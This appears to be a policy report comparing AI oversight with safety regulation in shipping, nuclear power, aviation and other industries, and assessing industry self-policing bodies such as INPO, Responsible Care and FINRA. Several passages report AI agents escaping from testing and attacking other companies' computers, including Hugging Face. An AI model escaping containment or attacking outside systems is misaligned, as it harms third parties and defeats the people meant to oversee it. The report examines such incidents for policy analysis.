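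The IMO is now repeating this process for ships that steer themselves. In May 2026 it adopted a code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The code is not mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). Governments plan to learn from its use, adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, a port inspector cannot detain a ship just for departing from the new code, though the ship must still comply with SOLAS.

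The new international safety code for autonomous ships covers ships with and without crew on board, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The master remains responsible for the ship even when not on board. The code thus settles which person must answer for what an autonomous system does, which AI developers' voluntary commitments often leave open.

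### Nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that countries do not have to adopt, although those that receive its help must apply them to the assisted work. Countries can also invite IAEA teams to review their reactors or regulators against the standards, but the teams cannot order changes. In 2007 one team advised Japan to clarify how its two nuclear safety bodies divided their work. Japan did not replace the two bodies with a single independent regulator until 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. EU law now requires member states to arrange an international review of their regulators at least every ten years.

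In the United States, a nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to operate. The NRC publishes regulatory guides that describe acceptable ways to meet its rules, but an operator can use any other method that satisfies them. If an operator promises only in a letter to follow a guide and then departs from it, the NRC can send a notice of deviation, which carries no fine. If the promise is part of the licence or the plant's quality assurance programme, the operator has broken a binding requirement and the NRC can fine it.

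An operator also needs the NRC's approval before it weakens the commitments in its quality assurance programme. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets an AI developer weaken its safety framework without such approval. The NRC's approach does much to stop companies from promising less over time, but it depends on officials who can judge whether a change makes a plant less safe.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and the operator must give them office space and immediate access. They can notice a skipped test within days. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations wholesale, so some of these details may change.

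### The five sectors compared

| Sector | Binding duty | Status of the standard | Power to enter | Sanction | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces (Britain) | Protect staff and public so far as reasonably practicable | Approved code is voluntary, but departing from it counts in court | At any reasonable time | Notices, unlimited fines, prison | On the employer, once prosecutors prove it departed from the code |
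| Workplaces (US) | Remove recognised hazards | Evidence of the hazard and of a feasible fix | With consent or a warrant | Fines and orders to correct | On OSHA |
| Medical devices (US) | Get clearance or approval where required; follow manufacturing rules | Recognised standard is optional, but a declaration of conformity must be true | At reasonable times, with notice | Seizure, injunction, recall | On the maker before sale; on the FDA in court |
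| Aviation (US) | Prove that the design meets safety regulations | One accepted method, which the maker must follow once the FAA accepts its plan | As a condition of certification | Refusal or suspension of a certificate; grounding | On the maker before certification; on the FAA in enforcement |
| Shipping | Hold valid safety certificates under SOLAS | Management code is compulsory; code for autonomous ships is voluntary | Officials can board in port | Detention or a ban from ports | Inspector needs clear grounds to look behind a certificate |
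| Nuclear power (US) | Hold a licence and obey NRC rules | Guide is optional, but binds once it is part of the licence or quality programme | Inspectors work at the plant | Fines, shutdown, loss of licence | On the applicant for a licence; on the NRC for a fine |

### What AI regulation shares with these industries

The EU's arrangement for general-purpose models is the closest to Britain's approved codes because it combines binding duties with a voluntary code. But the AI Act has no rule like section 17. South Korea's ministry can enter offices, much as British inspectors can, though only when it learns of a possible breach.

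The European Commission notes that the EU code's measures on risk responsibility also reflect these industries' management methods. For example, the code expects a developer to put staff in charge of monitoring risk, a role similar to shipping's designated person. These methods are easy to copy because they do not depend on knowing how dangerous the product is.

### What AI regulation lacks

China comes closest to licensing, because most public chatbots there must pass a government review. Elsewhere, developers of general-purpose models generally don't need a regulator's permission before release. A developer's safety framework resembles a manufacturer's certification plan, but no official has to accept it, so the developer alone decides what it must prove.

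Regulators could approve every AI model, or they could approve a developer's framework and let the company release models that comply with it. The NRC takes the second approach with a nuclear plant's quality programme, and the FDA's approval of planned software changes works in a similar way. The usual objection to licensing is that it would be too slow and would protect large companies from new competitors. This is a fair objection to approving every model, since certifying an airliner takes years and developers release several models in a year, but it is weaker against approving the framework.

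An operator cannot move a reactor abroad, and a port inspector can detain a ship in port, but a developer can copy a model to rented servers abroad within hours. In one respect a model is easier to inspect than a ship, because officials can test an exact copy while the original stays in use. The European Commission's right to demand access to weights and source code therefore gives it much of what a site visit would provide. To find out whether managers ignored a warning, officials would also need records and interviews.

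Pouget and Zuhdi judged in 2024 that AI standards were "incomplete and immature" compared with those of similar industries. They note that companies in fields such as medicine can use clinical literature and measurable outcomes to weigh a product's benefits against its risks. AI companies have no established equivalent for estimating the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon.

Aviation had a similar problem with software. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, so no company can prove by testing alone that a program meets the FAA's figure. DO-178C instead sets standards for how engineers write and check the software. That precedent only partly supports AI standards that focus on process, because engineers can trace each piece of aircraft code to a written requirement but can't do the same for the billions of numbers in a trained model.

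Inspectors in older industries know what to look for largely because companies must report what goes wrong. A US medical device maker must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. California's narrower rule for AI developers covers few of the near misses that would help officials write better tests.

Aviation agencies also encourage people to volunteer information. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and others, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. The American proposal of November 2026 to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents follows the same reasoning, but the FAA's waiver is narrower because it excludes accidents, deliberate violations and crimes. A waiver for AI companies would need similar limits to avoid protecting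 the most reckless of them.

Even without good data, a regulator could sometimes prove that AI companies recognise a hazard. When California sued OpenAI over agents that escaped from testing, the company's spokesperson said every major AI laboratory had found the same problem. Under the test in the loader case, that statement would be strong evidence of a recognised hazard. But the general duty clause protects only employees, and the agents attacked other companies' computers.

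### The untested model

The broken promise of outside testing would have very different consequences if these industries' rules covered AI developers. Suppose British law gave developers a general duty to control severe risks from their models, and an approved code called for outside evaluation. Prosecutors would only need to prove that nobody outside the company had tested the model. The developer would then have to show that its internal tests controlled the risk equally well. If the promise appeared only in the developer's own framework, the burden of proof would stay with the prosecutors unless a regulator had approved that framework as a code.

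Under an American general duty, the developer's framework would help prove that the developer recognised the danger. Officials would still have to show that an outside test was feasible and would have materially reduced the risk. They could easily show feasibility, because competitors arrange such tests. Showing that the test would have reduced the risk would be harder, since a test does so only if it finds something and the company acts on it.

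The FDA's rules would apply to the developer only if its application depended on the test. If it had signed a declaration that the model met a standard requiring outside evaluation, the declaration would be false, which would itself be a violation. The FAA would not issue a certificate until the developer completed the test in its accepted plan or agreed on an alternative. A port inspector might accept the developer's certificate and never ask about the test, unless something else looked wrong.

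The NRC's rules would be the strictest. If the promise were part of an approved quality programme, the developer could not drop it without permission, and an inspector working in its offices could ask for the evaluator's report before the model went on sale.

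## Does industry self-policing work without a regulator behind it?

Self-policing has changed companies' conduct mainly where outsiders inspected them and where companies that fell short could lose money or their licence, or their managers could lose their jobs. A government agency usually backed that threat. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had neither inspections nor penalties in the 1990s, and its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for AI, reportedly without government oversight, and have not announced how it would punish members that broke its rules.

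### Three industry bodies

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The main US chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers, dates from 2007, but its predecessor began in 1939 under a law that let brokers regulate themselves if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised them.

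| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | INPO, with its members | The trade association | FINRA, with the SEC's approval |
| Who inspects? | Teams that include staff from other companies' plants | Nobody from outside, as a rule | FINRA's own examiners |
| What can happen to a member that fails? | A bad grade, which other chief executives see and which can raise its insurance costs | No set penalty | A fine, suspension or expulsion |
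| Must a company join? | No, but every US operator has | Only to belong to the association | Yes, in general, if it deals with the public |
| Which public authority stands behind it? | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant | None, though environmental regulators enforced pollution law separately | The SEC, which also hears appeals |

### INPO and the threat of a shutdown

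About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching crews work and comparing what they do with its criteria. It then grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak openly, but the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine anyone, but its grades matter partly because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to carry about $1 billion of property insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The NRC also accepts INPO-accredited training programmes as meeting NRC rules.

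*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-policing body, takes its title from operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. His account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the regulator. INPO knew more about the plant's culture than the government did and had criticised its management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the chairman and president soon left.

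Unplanned automatic shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The improvement cannot all be credited to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. INPO's inspectors have also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole that leaking acid had eaten in the reactor vessel's lid and that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

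In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that offshore drilling have an institute similar to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but as a supplement to government regulation. It also warned that oil companies compete with each other much more directly than electric utilities did. AI developers also compete directly, which may make them reluctant to let a rival's engineers watch them work.

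### Responsible Care: a pledge without a penalty

Members of the chemical association had to commit to Responsible Care's codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. They assessed their own progress.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced their emissions faster than non-members. They followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database of emissions that factories must report under federal law. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join the program. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and they improved more slowly when measured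 relative to similar plants. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Because companies chose whether to join, members might have done even worse without the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study using data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But in a companion study they found that membership cut the likelihood of industrial accidents by more than two-thirds.

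The most likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary programme can help companies do what already serves their interests. For AI developers, that might include stopping a model from deleting a customer's files, but probably not paying for a test that only protects strangers.

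These results describe an older, weaker version of the programme, before the association began requiring independent certification in the mid-2000s. Researchers could obtain the results only because a law required factories to publish their emissions. No comparable public database exists for AI incidents.

### FINRA: real penalties, with the government above it

FINRA is a private body funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, monitors trading, licenses securities professionals and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). A broker it expels generally cannot keep doing business with the public.

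The penalties have had some effect. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru analysed FINRA's public records on financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about half of those caught in misconduct lost their jobs, though 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry again within a year.

Critics think FINRA goes easy on the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, because some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm that advises in securities lawsuits identified at least 13 candidates from public information.

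The SEC's supervision does not correct this leniency, but FINRA's power to expel members depends on that supervision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business under federal law without the government making the final decision.

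### The White House promises of 2023

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, with no inspector to check them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the companies' conduct against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. They gave credit only for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed.

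The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that protects its weights well can still score zero if it publishes nothing about it. A high score does not prove good conduct, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The largest developers would probably score better on disclosure today, because California now makes them publish how they secure their weights. The promises have also become more specific. According to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards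 by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet those dates.

In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", promising some independent testing and early warnings. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how the commitments will be enforced.

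### The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning

The idea of an AI industry body gained momentum in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the federal government to oversee the body, the industry to fund most of it, and independent experts to sit on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a legal condition of selling in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

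Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council and has generally opposed regulating the industry, preferred it to direct government control. The administration considered a version under the SEC. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the White House, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which cites The Information.

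The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI had confirmed the joint effort on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that its launch was planned for the end of the year or early 2027. The body would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors, without government oversight. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

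The best argument for the plan is speed. The companies have the engineers, computing power and money to start now, and Hassabis expects the tests to need updating about every three months, a pace few legislatures could match. A private body could also write the precise standards that a later law would need. But many of the July endorsements were for a body with federal oversight and a path to compulsory testing. The version The Information described has no federal oversight, and its reported functions do not include compulsory testing.

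Several critics therefore want a law as well. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical case for starting with volunteers but wants independent audits and a clear timetable for making the rules mandatory. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Gomez has a commercial interest, but a small developer would have good reason to worry if three larger rivals wrote the tests.

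Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not think self-policing is enough. He has asked Congress for mandatory audits and a power to block releases, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column. Sacks calls that plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot.

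### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors are unlikely to break it by sharing a method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon. An agreement to delay releases or slow development is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares the safer kind of cooperation to sharing technical information about cyberattacks, which federal officials approved in a 2014 policy statement.

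Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward suggested that existing law already allows cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane also said the three companies could work together without a waiver.

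Reassurance from officials does not bind private plaintiffs. On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs' evidence is largely that the other companies' leaders publicly welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day he published it. That looks like weak proof of an agreement, but a formal body with written rules would give a future plaintiff much better evidence.

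Industry rules that restrict competition may be illegal even if they are meant to protect safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Enforcing rules with penalties is legally riskier. In 1941 the Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that sent shoppers to inspect stores for copied designs, fined members who broke its rules and organised a boycott of offending stores. FINRA can use similar methods because Congress authorised them and the SEC supervises them. An AI body without a regulator may repeat the failure of Responsible Care if it has no penalties, but if it shuts out companies that break its rules, they may sue.

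### Which conditions mattered

Three programmes cannot prove whether inspections or a government agency's backing makes self-policing work, particularly as INPO and FINRA had both while the early Responsible Care had neither. Still, the Peach Bottom case suggests that inspection alone is not enough, since INPO's criticism had little effect until the NRC closed the plant. FINRA's record suggests that a regulator and strong formal powers are not enough either if the self-policing body hesitates to use those powers against the members who fund it.

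Responsible Care's accident results are the main evidence that a pledge can work by itself, and they fit a case where companies suffer directly from their own failures. Nuclear operators also had this incentive, because they expected the public to blame all of them for one accident. AI developers have begun to talk the same way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged every company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. But AI companies also gain customers when a rival delays a model, so they have a strong reason to break ranks despite their shared fear.

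Amodei's essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. The evaluators could still discover a great deal, but their findings would matter most if a regulator received them, or if an insurer or a large customer required good results as a condition of doing business.

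### The untested model

Suppose the developer in the test case has joined the planned AI body, which requires an outside test before every release. If the body worked like the early Responsible Care program, the developer would assess itself and face no consequences for skipping the test. If it worked like INPO, a visiting team might discover the missing test within two years and tell the chief executive in private. The developer's insurance might then cost more, if its insurer used the body's grades, but its customers would not learn that the test had been skipped.

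A body with FINRA's powers could fine the developer or expel it. A stockbroker expelled from FINRA can no longer do business with the public, but an expelled AI developer could go on selling the model. The other members could make expulsion more effective by agreeing to deny the developer something it needs, such as the computing power that Google rents out, but they would risk the kind of lawsuit the dress designers lost.

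Existing law might help the body indirectly. The FTC could act if the developer had advertised that it followed the body's rules, and California could seek a fine if a large developer had promised to follow them in its safety framework.
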